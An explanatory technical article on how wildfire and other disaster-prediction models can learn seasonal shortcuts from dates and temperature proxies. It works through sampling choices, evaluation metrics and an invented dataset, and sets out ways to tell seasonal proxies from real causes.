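# Seasonal and temperature proxies as shortcuts in models trained on past disasters, and how to test for them

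## Basic terms: event records, seasonal proxies and shortcuts

A seasonal shortcut is a rule that predicts disasters from the time of year instead of the conditions that cause them. Models of wildfires, landslides, power outages and epidemics can learn such shortcuts because they are trained on an event record (a dated list of past disasters), and most of these disasters cluster in particular seasons. A model can get the season directly from the date or indirectly from a seasonal proxy, a variable that rises and falls with the calendar, most obviously temperature. The shortcut scores well as long as disasters occur in their usual months, but fails when one occurs at an unusual time of year or the climate shifts.

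The normal fire season along the Front Range of Colorado runs from May to September, so nearly all the fires in the training data of a model built on past fires there would have burned on warm days. The Marshall fire started on 30 December 2021 and destroyed or damaged nearly 1,100 houses. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Colorado Faces Winter Urban Firestorm*, gusts reached 115 miles per hour, eastern Boulder County was in extreme drought, and vegetation that had grown thick after a wet spring had dried into tinder. The climate research centre NC CASC (2022) adds that winds stayed above 45 miles per hour for eight hours, after the second-driest August to December in Boulder since 1893. A model that had learned to respond to wind and dry grass would rate such a day as dangerous, while one that had learned to respond to heat would rate it as fairly safe. The two could still have scored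 about the same on test data from ordinary years.

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 burned nearly 40,000 acres, destroyed about 16,000 structures and killed 31 people, according to *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026). In *2025 California wildfires*, the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF traces the fuel to a long wet spell that ended in late summer 2024, followed by an exceptionally dry autumn and early winter. ECMWF's *Scientists present new ML tool for improved fire prediction* notes that forecasts marked broad areas as very flammable but did not identify the most likely ignition spots. The fires came at an unusual time of year, but the dry conditions revealed at least part of the danger.

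### From event record to training data

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs a set of features (measured quantities such as temperature, wind or distance to a road) with a label, here "event" or "no event". An event record supplies only the "event" examples, so modellers have to choose the "no event" examples, or negatives. That choice strongly affects how well the season predicts the label.

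Prapas, Kondylatos and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Methods for Daily Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, show the whole procedure for Greece. They divided the country and its surroundings into cells of one square kilometre and compiled data on each cell's weather, vegetation, terrain, roads and population for each day from 2009 to 2020. The event record came from a European database of burned areas larger than 30 hectares. Every burned cell became a positive example. For negative examples, they drew twice as many cells from days without fires, with the same mix of land cover as the burned cells, so that a model could not succeed by learning which types of land cover burn.

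They do not describe a similar match on date. Alvi, Costa Saura and Epicoco (2026) point out in *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* that Mediterranean fires concentrate in July, August and September. Days without any fire in the study area probably fall mostly outside those months. If so, the positives in the training data come from hotter days than the negatives.

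Other teams chose their negatives differently. Alvi and colleagues took them only from between the first and last fire of each year, which excludes deep winter in most years, although one fire in March and another in November would stretch that window across most of the year. In *Mesogeos* (Kondylatos, Prapas and colleagues, 2023), a Mediterranean dataset of 8,574 ignitions and 17,148 negatives, each negative lies more than 62 kilometres from any fire that started that day. *CanadaFireSat* (2025) spread its negatives evenly across the values of a fire-weather index within each province. Its developers still found that the mix of negatives changed from year to year and that this changed the models' scores, and they built a second, harder test set to measure the effect.

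No rule of this kind can guarantee that an event-free example was "safe". Prapas and colleagues stress that the same conditions may or may not produce a fire, since a fire also needs a spark. *BCWildfire* (2025) has 338,425 fire examples and exactly twice as many negatives, and the conditions before fires and non-fires overlap substantially. Even a very good model will therefore make errors, and a variable that separates the two groups cleanly deserves some suspicion.

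### What a test score promises

Developers train a model on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on another part, the test set. They often split the data at random. Prapas and colleagues argue that a random split overstates how well a fire model will do in the real world, because forecasting means learning from the past to predict the future. They instead trained their models on data from 2009–2018, tuned them on 2019 and tested them on 2020.

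A split by year is clearly better, but it does little to control for season. The summer of 2020 was hot and full of fires, like the summers before it, so a model that had learned only "hot means fire" would also do well in the test year. A good test score indicates good performance on data that resemble the training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, nobody can tell the intended rule from a shortcut from the score alone.

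Scores also depend on evaluation choices, such as whether near misses count. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, trained a California fire model on June to August 2024 and tested it on October, alongside ten general-purpose weather and Earth-observation models. Most of the ten scored close to zero when a prediction had to match the exact cell and time. When near misses also counted, the scores rose and the ranking changed, with one model falling from first to sixth on the same outputs.

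In another kind of reversal, Alvi and colleagues found that the network with the lowest scores on their test set did best when they ran every model on daily maps of the whole region. On 40% of the days with fires, it flagged more than 99% of the burning cells. Those maps covered only July to September, so its top ranking applies only to the peak season, and it could still miss a fire in December.

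### Confounders, proxies and shortcuts

A small causal diagram helps distinguish the terms. Its three points represent season, temperature and events, and an arrow from one point to another means the first influences the second.

- Season → temperature. Summers are warmer than winters.
- Season → events. The time of year changes how dry the vegetation is, how often lightning strikes and how many people light campfires.
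- Temperature → events, drawn as a dashed line. Heat may help to cause the events, or it may not.

Season is a confounder in this diagram because it influences both a predictor (temperature) and the outcome (events), which creates an association between them. If the dashed arrow is absent, temperature and events will still be associated in the data, but warming a given day by ten degrees would not change its chance of an event. If the arrow is present, the association combines a real effect of temperature with the influence of season, and the raw data do not show how much each contributes.

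Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" loosely, for any misleading feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning. That usage makes sense here because the misleading feature (temperature) and the confounder (season) are different things.

Temperature in either version of the diagram is a seasonal proxy, meaning a variable that predicts events wholly or partly because it indicates the time of year. Day length is a clearer example, since it hardly ever causes a fire but identifies the date almost exactly, except that a spring date and an autumn date can have the same day length. A shortcut is a rule inside a trained model that works on the training data and similar test data but fails under the conditions where people mean to use the model. Whether a variable is a proxy depends on the variable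 and the data, so a model trained on data with a strong seasonal proxy may not learn the shortcut.

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on its purpose. "Summer is worse" is a good rule for setting next year's monthly firefighting budget, but it becomes a shortcut when a fire service wants to know whether tomorrow is dangerous.

The rule fails on out-of-distribution dates, when the link between season, weather and events differs from the link in the training record. Most January days in Colorado are cold and free of fire, as in the record, and a model that relies on temperature handles them well. The 30th of December 2021 was out of distribution because severe fire weather had hardly ever occurred in December. Dates outside winter can also be out of distribution. In a cool, wet July, the same model would raise false alarms on any warm day between the rains.

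### Accuracy, recall and the two areas

Most classifiers give each example a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a prediction of an event. Four outcomes are possible: a true positive (a predicted event that happened), a false positive (a false alarm), a false negative (a missed event) and a true negative (no event predicted, and none happened). The simpler performance measures are ratios of these counts.

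- Accuracy is the share of all examples that the model gets right.
- Recall is the share of actual events that it catches, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, or true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example in which precision falls while accuracy stays the same. A classifier catches 60% of events and wrongly flags 40% of non-events. With ten events and ten non-events, its accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With five events and fifteen non-events, its accuracy is still 0.6, but it raises three correct alarms and six false ones, so its precision drops to 0.33.

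The other two measures do without a fixed threshold. AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. The curve in question plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of non-events that the model flags, as the threshold moves. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the area in a form that makes the link plain:

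$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen event, and FPR(t) is the share of non-events that score above it. The average of that share over all events is the chance that a random non-event scores higher than a random event. Subtracting this average from one gives the chance that the event scores higher. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The best of the Greek models reached 0.926.

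The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes a plot of precision against recall in the same way. Its baseline varies, because a model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of events in the data, which is one third when negatives outnumber events two to one. One third is therefore the baseline for the 0.85 to 0.86 that Kondylatos and colleagues report.

Researchers disagree about which area to prefer. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-recall curve when events are rare, since it shows how many alarms will be false. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that precision depends on the share of events in a particular dataset. In their simulations, a classifier at a fixed operating point had a precision of 0.87 with nine non-events per event and 0.39 with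 ninety-nine, while its AUC stayed the same. Developers of disaster models choose the two-to-one ratio themselves, and events are far rarer on a real map, so a published precision or AUPRC is a poor guide to false alarms in the field.

McDermott and colleagues add another objection, that AUPRC tends to reward improvements in the subgroup where events are more common. They prove this for cases where events in the other subgroup are rare enough and the model's probabilities there are accurate. On real datasets, with groups defined by sex and race, they found the effect when event rates differed widely between groups, and mixed results otherwise. If the same applies to seasons, and events are more common in summer than in winter, selecting models by AUPRC may favor those that perform better in summer.

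Seasonality can also inflate AUC, because many of the pairs it compares consist of a summer event and a winter non-event, which a model can rank correctly from the season alone. Recall can hide poor performance in the off-season. If 5% of fires come in winter, a model can miss all of them and still have a recall of 95%.

### An invented dataset

Real records mix many causes, and nobody knows the true strength of each. In a small invented dataset these strengths are known, so we can check what each test finds and what each remedy does. The dataset has 100 event days and 100 event-free days, from a year divided into a warm half and a cold half.

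| Half-year | Event days (with dry wind) | Event-free days (with dry wind) | Temperature: mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80 (56) | 20 (6) | 25 °C, 4 °C |
| Cold | 20 (14) | 80 (24) | 10 °C, 4 °C |

Dry wind drives the events. In both halves of the year, it blows on 70% of event days and 30% of event-free days. Within each half, temperature follows a normal distribution and has no link to events or wind. The dashed arrow from temperature to events in the causal diagram is therefore absent, and any information temperature gives about events comes through the season.

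The clustering of events in the warm half could have a real cause that the data do not record, such as more campfires, or it could come from how someone picked the event-free days. A model trained on the 200 days gets temperature and dry wind as features, and sometimes the date. The 14 cold-half event days with dry wind correspond to the day of the Marshall fire.

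## How a model comes to learn the season

A model can learn a seasonal shortcut only if it can infer the season from its inputs and the season helps it predict the label. Dates and seasonal proxies let it infer the season. The choice of event-free examples and the gaps in the event record determine how well the season predicts the label.

### Date features

The most direct route is a column for the month or the day of the year. A plain day number has an awkward jump in it, since 31 December is day 365 and 1 January is day 1, so modellers often place the date on a circle instead. He, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AI Decodes Historical Chinese Archives to Reveal Lost Climate History*, did this in a model that estimates past rainfall from written reports of floods and droughts. They turned the starting date of each year-long series into two numbers:

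$$\left(\sin\frac{2\pi d}{D},\ \cos\frac{2\pi d}{D}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the day of the year and $D$ the number of days in that year. They had good reason to include the date, because the old records follow the Chinese calendar, whose new year moves between 21 January and 20 February. In a disaster classifier, though, the same sine and cosine make a seasonal rule easy to learn. Any weighted sum of the two is a smooth wave with one peak and one trough a year, and the weights set the height and date of the peak. Even logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, can therefore represent a fire season with just two weights.

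### Why the best classifier follows the season

The invented dataset shows how much a model gains from knowing the season. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. Positive log-odds mean that an event is more likely than not. Season ($s$) and dry wind ($w$) are independent of each other among event days, and also among event-free days, so Bayes' rule lets us add up their contributions:

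$$\ln\frac{P(\text{event}\mid s,w)}{P(\text{none}\mid s,w)}=\ln\frac{P(\text{event})}{P(\text{none})}+\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{event})}{P(s\mid\text{none})}+\ln\frac{P(w\mid\text{event})}{P(w\mid\text{none})}$$

The first term is zero because the dataset has 100 event days and 100 event-free days. The warm half of the year contains 80% of the event days and 20% of the event-free days, so a warm-half date contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 and a cold-half date contributes −1.39. Dry wind contributes ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85, and its absence contributes −0.85.

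| Kind of day | Total log-odds | Share that are event days | Best yes/no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm half, dry wind | +2.23 | 56 of 62 (90%) | Event |
| Warm half, no dry wind | +0.54 | 24 of 38 (63%) | Event |
| Cold half, dry wind | −0.54 | 14 of 38 (37%) | No event |
| Cold half, no dry wind | −2.23 | 6 of 62 (10%) | No event |

Once the half of the year is known, the wind never changes the most accurate yes/no prediction. The rule "warm half means event" is right on 80% of days, as often as the best possible classifier, while the rule "dry wind means event" is right on only 70%. So a model that ignores the wind here has learned the most accurate rule, even though that rule misses all 14 cold-half event days with dry wind.

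The wind still affects the probabilities. Lowering the alarm threshold from 50% to 35% would catch those 14 days but add 24 false alarms. Accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%, so a developer who chose the threshold by accuracy would not make that change.

The season outweighs dry wind only because the model has so little data on the real causes. Suppose the dataset also recorded dry vegetation, which was as informative as dry wind and independent of it both among event days and among event-free days. On a cold-half day with both, they would contribute +1.69, which outweighs the season's −1.39. Good measurements of the causes therefore weaken the shortcut, while a coarse or noisy wind field strengthens it.

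### Variables that carry the date

Deleting the date column hardly helps, because a model can still infer the half-year from the temperature. In the invented dataset, a cutoff of 17.5 °C lies halfway between the mean temperatures of the two half-years, 1.875 standard deviations from each, so it identifies the half-year correctly on about 97% of days. The rule "above 17.5 °C means event" is right on 78% of days, compared with 80% for a rule based on the date. A model that uses the exact temperature relies slightly more on wind, but wind can change its prediction only between about 15.8 and 19.2 °C, a range that covers about 6% of days.

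Real models usually have several such variables. The Mesogeos inputs that Kondylatos and colleagues compiled include air temperature, daytime and night-time land temperature, solar radiation, leaf area and a satellite measure of vegetation greenness. Solar radiation under a clear sky depends on the height of the sun and the length of the day, so at a given place it closely tracks the date, apart from the effect of cloud. Greenness comes in 16-day steps and leaf area in 8-day steps, so they carry little information about one day's weather, but they track the yearly growth and drying of plants. The Greek models of Alvi and colleagues have no date among their 24 inputs, but five of the inputs (greenness, air temperature, dew point and the two land temperatures) follow the seasons.

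A model can identify the season more reliably by combining proxies. If a second variable separated the invented half-years as well as temperature does, with independent errors, the average of the two (on a common scale) would identify the half-year on 99.6% of days. The gain would be smaller for real temperature and greenness, whose errors are not fully independent. Models trained on Mesogeos also receive data from the previous 30 days, which reduces the effect of an unusually cool day in July. Unlike a single temperature, those 30 days also show whether temperatures are rising or falling, which helps to distinguish April from October.

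The proxies are still useful evidence about fires. *BCWildfire* strongly links ignition to rising temperature, falling rainfall, drying surface soil and a build-up of fuel. These changes can make a fire more likely, but some of them also happen every year as summer approaches. A model can use the same measurements to infer the date or to assess the fuel, and removing them takes away both kinds of information.

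### The choice of event-free days

The season's contribution to the log-odds depends on the share of events that fall in a given half-year, divided by the share of event-free days that do. The event record determines the first share, and whoever samples the event-free days determines the second. In the invented dataset, we can keep all 100 event days and change only where the 100 event-free days come from.

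| Event-free days from the warm half | Log-odds for warm / cold half | "Warm half means event" is right on | "Dry wind means event" is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | +1.39 / −1.39 | 80% | 70% |
| 50 of 100 | +0.47 / −0.92 | 65% | 70% |
| 80 of 100 | 0 / 0 | 50% | 70% |

The events and the wind are the same in every row, but the seasonal rule goes from being the better of the two rules to doing no better than chance. The last row uses season-matched sampling, one of the remedies in a later section. So a strong seasonal signal in a training set is poor evidence that the season matters much in nature, unless we know how the modellers picked the event-free days.

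The number of event-free days also matters. Wildfire datasets commonly use two for every fire, which lowers all the log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69, compared with using one. With 200 event-free days in the original proportions, the best yes/no classifier now uses the wind, but only in the warm half of the year, so it flags only warm-half days with dry wind. The estimated chance of an event on a cold-half day with dry wind drops from 37% to 23%, even further below the alarm threshold.

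### Sampling rules in wildfire datasets

Published sampling rules differ in which shortcuts they leave available to a model. The comparison below is inferred from the rules, because their developers did not measure how much each model relied on the season.

Prapas and colleagues matched their no-fire examples to the fires by land cover but apparently not by date, so a model can probably learn a seasonal shortcut most easily from their design.

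In Mesogeos, Kondylatos and colleagues kept the land-cover match but allowed event-free examples on days with fires, as long as they lay outside the 62-kilometre buffer. An event-free example can therefore come from a hot August day in Spain when there is a fire in Greece. The more such examples the dataset contains, the less a model gains from learning the season. The rule does not itself balance the time of year, though, and if the dates were spread evenly over the calendar, most event-free examples would still fall outside the summer. The buffer is meant to exclude cells that were in great danger but happened not to burn, but it also removes many comparisons between places under the same weather. The remaining comparisons are mostly between different kinds of weather, which temperature alone can partly separate.

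Alvi and colleagues applied two restrictions that have opposite effects on how well the season separates fire examples from event-free ones. They kept only the period between each year's first and last fire, which removes most of the easy winter days. But they also took event-free examples only from days without a fire anywhere in a region of 1,253 by 983 kilometres that includes Greece, the Balkans and western Turkey. This excludes most days in high summer, when a region of that size usually has a fire somewhere. Of the 149 July-to-September days on which they later ran their models, 103 had at least one fire. For one analysis of fire-free days in August 2021, they found so few that they added three from August 2020.

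The fire-free days in the training data should therefore cluster near the start and end of the fire season, and those from midsummer should tend to be days when the whole region was cool, damp or calm. A model could do well by recognising the edges of the season or this region-wide weather, without learning much about which places are in danger. Some land types may also reveal the label, because the fires in the data come only from types that burn often, while the fire-free examples come from a wider range, including types with no recorded fire.

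Keeping the fire and event-free examples distinct had a practical purpose. Event-free examples that closely resembled fires made the models predict too much fire across the map, and false alarms burden firefighters. But the more clearly the two groups differ, the more rules can separate them, including rules that have little to do with fire. *CanadaFireSat* tries to make the groups harder to separate by spreading its event-free examples across fire-weather values.

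Of the four networks, a ConvLSTM came last on the sampled test set but first on daily maps of the whole region. Its input is a sequence of maps covering ten days, while the other three are convolutional networks that use a single day. On the test set, the ConvLSTM had a recall of 0.87, against 0.89 to 0.90 for the others, and a precision of 0.73, against 0.77 to 0.78. On the daily maps, it flagged 92% of the burning cells on the median fire day, against 82% to 84% for the others, and raised the fewest false alarms on fire-free days.

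Alvi and colleagues credit the ConvLSTM's ability to combine fast changes in weather with slow changes in vegetation. Sampling may also have contributed. Their test set contains event-free days from the whole fire season, so knowing the time of year helps, but it helps much less on the daily maps, which cover only July to September. A network that relied on the season would therefore lose some of its advantage on the maps. This explanation is uncertain, because the ConvLSTM receives ten days of weather and could probably recognise the season at least as well as the other models.

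Retraining a network on the same data is unlikely to remove a rule that the data support. Alvi and colleagues trained seven copies of the ConvLSTM from different random starting points and compared them on 25 days. On 22 of those days, most of the copies caught exactly the same share of the burning cells, and on 27 August 2021 all seven missed every burning cell. This shows that copies trained on the same examples can make the same error, although a seasonal rule is unlikely to have caused this one, because it came at the height of the fire season.

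### Records that favour some seasons

Even perfectly balanced sampling cannot correct an event record that covers some months better than others. He and colleagues worked with a digital archive of Chinese reports from 1368 to 1911, based on a compilation of 7,835 historical sources. Most of its events fall in summer and the fewest in winter, a pattern they call a seasonal bias. Some of the summer peak must be real, because May to September is the main rainy season in eastern China. But the archive also counts reports of damaged crops as evidence of flood or drought, and chroniclers had more crops to report on in the growing season. The dates alone don't show how much of the peak comes from the weather and how much from reporting habits.

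Their training method shows how such a bias passes from a record into a model. No reliable rain-gauge data exist for the period, so they used 1,710 years of simulated climate and labelled the most extreme months as floods and droughts. For each place and calendar month, they labelled as many events as the chroniclers had recorded. This suits their purpose, since the model has to interpret the archive as it is. But because few people wrote about winter events, a disaster classifier trained this way would learn that such events are rare.

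The model was also less accurate in winter, the season with fewer records. On held-out simulated years, its estimates explained 48% of the variation in summer rainfall and 38% in winter. For single months, the figure ranged from 41% in May to 29% in January. He and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the sparse records and to rainfall varying more over shorter periods.

A reporting bias alone could produce the invented dataset. Suppose 100 events happened in each half of the year, and observers recorded 80% of those in the warm half but only 20% of those in the cold half. The record would then contain 80 warm-half and 20 cold-half events, as in the table, although the season had no effect on the events themselves. Anyone looking for event-free days could also pick the days of the 80 unrecorded cold-half events, so some real disasters could enter the training data with the label "no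 event".

Modern catalogues also have gaps. Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026), in *TailWeather*, built a global dataset of locally rare weather and compared it with EM-DAT, an international disaster database. For heat, cold, wind and drought, more than half of the world's land had fewer than five recorded disaster days between 1996 and 2023, yet the weather there was generally no quieter than elsewhere. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that no event occurred, although the comparison shows a bias by place and does not measure one by season.

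They also found that imprecise dates matter. Many EM-DAT entries give only a month, and a few only a year. With a margin of two days around every reported date, 46.6% of 219 heat disasters coincided with rare heat, and 63.2% of 288 cold disasters coincided with rare cold. When they widened the margin to 15 days for entries dated to the month and 182 days for those dated to the year, the shares rose to 55.3% and 76.7%. A wider margin also produces more matches by chance, so wrong dates may not explain the whole increase.

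Recording an event's date two weeks off weakens its measured link to the real cause far more than its link to the season. Suppose half of the event days in the invented example were given a wrong date in the same half of the year, and dry wind blew on those dates as often as on event-free days. Dry wind would then appear on 50% of recorded event days instead of 70%. Its contribution to the log-odds would fall from +0.85 to +0.51, and the contribution of its absence would shrink from −0.85 to −0.34, while the season's would stay at ±1.39. Inaccurate dates therefore make a model rely more on the season, even when the record covers every month equally well.

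Wildfire records have the same problem on a smaller scale. The European burned-area database does not always give the day a fire started, so Kondylatos and colleagues dated each fire by the earliest satellite detection of heat within one kilometre of the burned area and seven days of the reported start. They dropped fires without any such detection, and say some dates are probably still wrong.

### What research on shortcuts adds

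The log-odds calculation describes an ideal learner, which weights each clue in proportion to the evidence it provides. Research on shortcuts suggests that real learners often give easy clues too much weight.

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. A well-known example in machine learning is a 2016 classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its makers deliberately chose training photographs that would teach it this shortcut, to see whether people would notice, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

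Geirhos and colleagues describe a closer parallel to the seasonal case. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A disaster model does the same with months if it recognises July and applies July's event rate. They add that larger datasets do not remove these shortcuts, because the bias grows with the data. Another twenty years of fire records, for example, would still show fires concentrated in summer.

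Two proposed explanations for why networks rely on easy clues date from around 2020. Simplicity bias is a tendency to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, even when the complicated ones are more reliable. In gradient starvation, a clue that removes most of the error early in training leaves little to drive the learning of anything else, because training changes each weight in proportion to the error that remains on the examples.

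The invented dataset gives a sense of the size of this effect. Code dry wind as +1 and its absence as −1, and suppose the model has so far learned only the season, which is right on a share $a$ of days and which the model trusts to exactly that degree. The average push on the wind's weight is then

$$g = 2a(1-a)\times 0.4$$

where 0.4 is the difference between 70% and 30%. Before the model has learned anything, $a$ is 0.5 and the push is 0.20. Once it has learned the invented season, $a$ is 0.8 and the push is 0.13, so learning about the wind slows down but continues. If nearly all the event-free days came from winter and nearly all the events from summer, $a$ might be 0.99, and the push would be only 0.008. Starvation is therefore mainly a danger when the sampling separates the seasons almost perfectly. Even then, a simple model trained for long enough would eventually give the wind its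 proper weight, but developers often stop training early.

Recent theory supports parts of this account. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on data with a simple misleading feature and two inputs that are informative only in combination. The paper proves that the misleading feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it, and that it always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Predicting fire danger that requires both wind and dry fuel is a milder version of this task. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a misleading feature can improve the test score when the test data resemble the training data, as relying on the season does in the invented dataset.

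Experiments on time series show that the effect is common but not universal. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, added a small spike to the start of every training series in one of two classes, but not to the test series. On a dataset of recorded hand movements, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly harmed the network on 24 of the 40 datasets. These results probably overstate the risk for a large fire dataset, because the spike predicted the class perfectly in training, which the season does not, and many of the training sets had fewer than a hundred series.

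A test on tabular data used a shortcut closer in strength to a real seasonal signal. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) added an artificial feature that averaged 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal numbers of each, predicting positive whenever the feature exceeded 0.5 would be right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than the invented season. They reversed the link in the test data, much as the Marshall fire reversed the usual link between warmth and fire.

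On a heart-disease dataset, logistic regression then scored 0.49, down from 0.84 on the original data, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) scored 0.68, down from 0.91. TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets with known causal structures, scored 0.87, down from 0.96. On a bank dataset, every model stayed at 0.90 or above, but on a dataset of law students, TabPFN fell to 0.21 and the random forest did best, at 0.56. The choice of model can make a large difference, but no model in the comparison did well on every dataset, and a good result on one dataset is little evidence of a good result on another.

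## Telling a seasonal shortcut from a seasonal cause and from data leakage

A model that relies on the season can be valid, because summer may be more dangerous than winter and heat may cause some of the events. Whether the model is wrong depends on how temperature affects risk within a season and on where people intend to use the model.

### Proxies and drivers

Temperature is a pure seasonal proxy if it adds nothing to the prediction once we know the season:

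$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{temperature},\text{season})=P(\text{event}\mid\text{season})$$

The invented dataset meets this condition because 80% of days in its warm half are event days, whether the temperature is 20 °C or 30 °C.

Temperature is a driver if changing it changes the risk while the season stays fixed. In the notation of causal research, the following chance then varies with $t$:

$$P(\text{event}\mid do(\text{temperature}=t),\ \text{season})$$

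The "do" means that something sets the temperature to $t$ from outside, which differs from picking out days that happened to be that warm.

Many variables are both a shortcut and a cause. Suppose that event days in the invented dataset were 2 °C warmer than event-free days in the same half of the year (26 against 24 °C in the warm half, 11 against 9 °C in the cold half), because heat itself made events more likely. Warming a cold-half day from 10 to 25 °C would then raise its chance of an event from 20% to 62%. A model trained on temperature without the date would predict 80%, because it combines the effect of heat with the difference between seasons. In the original dataset, where heat has no effect, the model would also predict 80%, but the true chance would stay at 20%.

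The two criteria don't always agree. Hot July days tend to be sunny and dry, so temperature could improve predictions within July even if dryness caused all the damage. A variable can therefore fail the test for a pure proxy without being a driver. A pure proxy can also look like a driver if we measure the season too coarsely. July is hotter than May, so temperature still helps identify the month within the warm half-year. Comparing days from the same week would avoid this, but the invented dataset has only 20 event days in the cold half-year, fewer than one per week.

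Neither criterion works if temperature hardly varies within a season. *HaorFloodAlert* (Koli, Jely and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood-warning system for wetlands in Bangladesh. Subtracting each month's average temperature reduced the correlation between temperature and floods from 0.57 to −0.03. The subtraction also left the temperature feature with practically no variation, so these data could not have revealed an effect of heat even if one existed, and the drop does not show that temperature was purely a proxy for season.

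People often choose an explanation without any such check. *Prediction of Respiratory Syncytial Virus-Associated Hospitalizations Using Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hospitalisation rates for this common virus of the lungs and airways had correlations of −0.44 to −0.46 with measures of temperature and −0.39 with the amount of water vapour in the air. The paper links the temperature correlations to the virus's autumn and winter peak, and takes the humidity correlation as a sign that the virus spreads more easily in dry air. Either explanation would fit either correlation, since cold air holds little water vapour and both variables fall in winter.

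### The case for using the season

Many modellers put the season into their models on purpose, and they have a respectable argument for it:

1. The seasonal pattern of events is stable.
2. The dates on which people will use the model resemble those in the record.
3. Users want the total risk on a given day, including the part they could have guessed from the calendar.
4. A model that ignores the season therefore throws away valid information and forecasts less well.

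In *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026) tried to predict new episodes of mildew risk three to seven days ahead. Neural networks that received only the date caught 7 of the 8 episodes in the test year, and a simple table of monthly averages caught 6. Models that received only weather did much worse, and adding weather to the date helped some models but not others.

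The date can also stand in for causes that weather data miss. People start more than 60% of recorded wildfires in the western United States (Pourmohamad, 2026, *Predictive Understanding of Wildfire Ignitions Across the Western United States*), and habits such as camping follow the calendar. That study uses the day of the year to represent seasonal patterns and annual temperature to represent climate. Their effects are easier to separate than those of day of year and daily temperature, because an annual figure reveals little about the month. A wildfire simulator has to reflect the fact that fires are not spread evenly over the year. *FireGen* (2026) uses sine and cosine terms for the month when modelling how often fires occur, and in several regions the fitted weights put the peak at about August.

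The argument is valid, so any objection has to be to a premise.

Part of the seasonal pattern may exist only in the training data. In the invented record, 80% of events fall in the warm half of the year. If events are rare, the event-free days of a real year divide about evenly between the halves, so the odds of an event are about 4 times as high on a warm-half day as on a cold-half day. In the training set they are 16 times as high, because whoever picked the 100 event-free days took 80 of them from the cold half. A user who wants the total risk would get the wrong figure, so modellers who keep season in the model should check its weight against how often events really occur in each part of the year.

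The vineyard study has a different problem because its labels come from records of fungicide treatment, and growers may spray partly by the calendar. That pattern is stable as long as they keep doing so, but a warning system is meant to change when growers spray, so a successful one would undo the pattern it had learned. Dimitrovski and colleagues treat the labels as a guide to how growers manage risk and don't assume that each one marks an infection. They also had only four years of data from one site.

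**Do future dates resemble the record?** Most do, which is why average scores nearly always favour using the season. But the exceptions can be very damaging, as with the Marshall fire and the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which Google's flu-tracking service missed and which came outside the usual flu season. Whether better forecasts on all other days justify a few bad misses depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. In the invented dataset, catching the 14 cold-half event days with dry wind means accepting 24 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed event does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a fire that destroys a thousand houses surely does.

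**Do users want the total risk?** That depends on the decision, even within one fire service. An insurer setting an annual premium wants it, but a duty officer on 30 December already knows the season. In the invented dataset, a model that relies on the season alone would give every day in the cold half of the year a 20% chance of an event, so the officer would learn nothing new from it. Adding wind separates those days into some with a 37% chance and others with a 10% chance. The officer still needs the total risk to compare days from different seasons, for example when deciding whether to save part of the budget for July.

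### A wet day in July and a windy day in January

The disagreement is greatest on days when the season and the weather suggest opposite predictions, such as a hot, wet July day or a dry, windy January day. In the invented dataset, the July day is a warm-half day without dry wind, and the January day is a cold-half day with it. The table shows the share of such days that are event days under three choices of event-free days, with the same 100 event days each time.

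| Event-free days from the warm half | July day, no dry wind | January day, dry wind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 50 of 100 | 41% | 48% |
| 80 of 100 | 30% | 70% |

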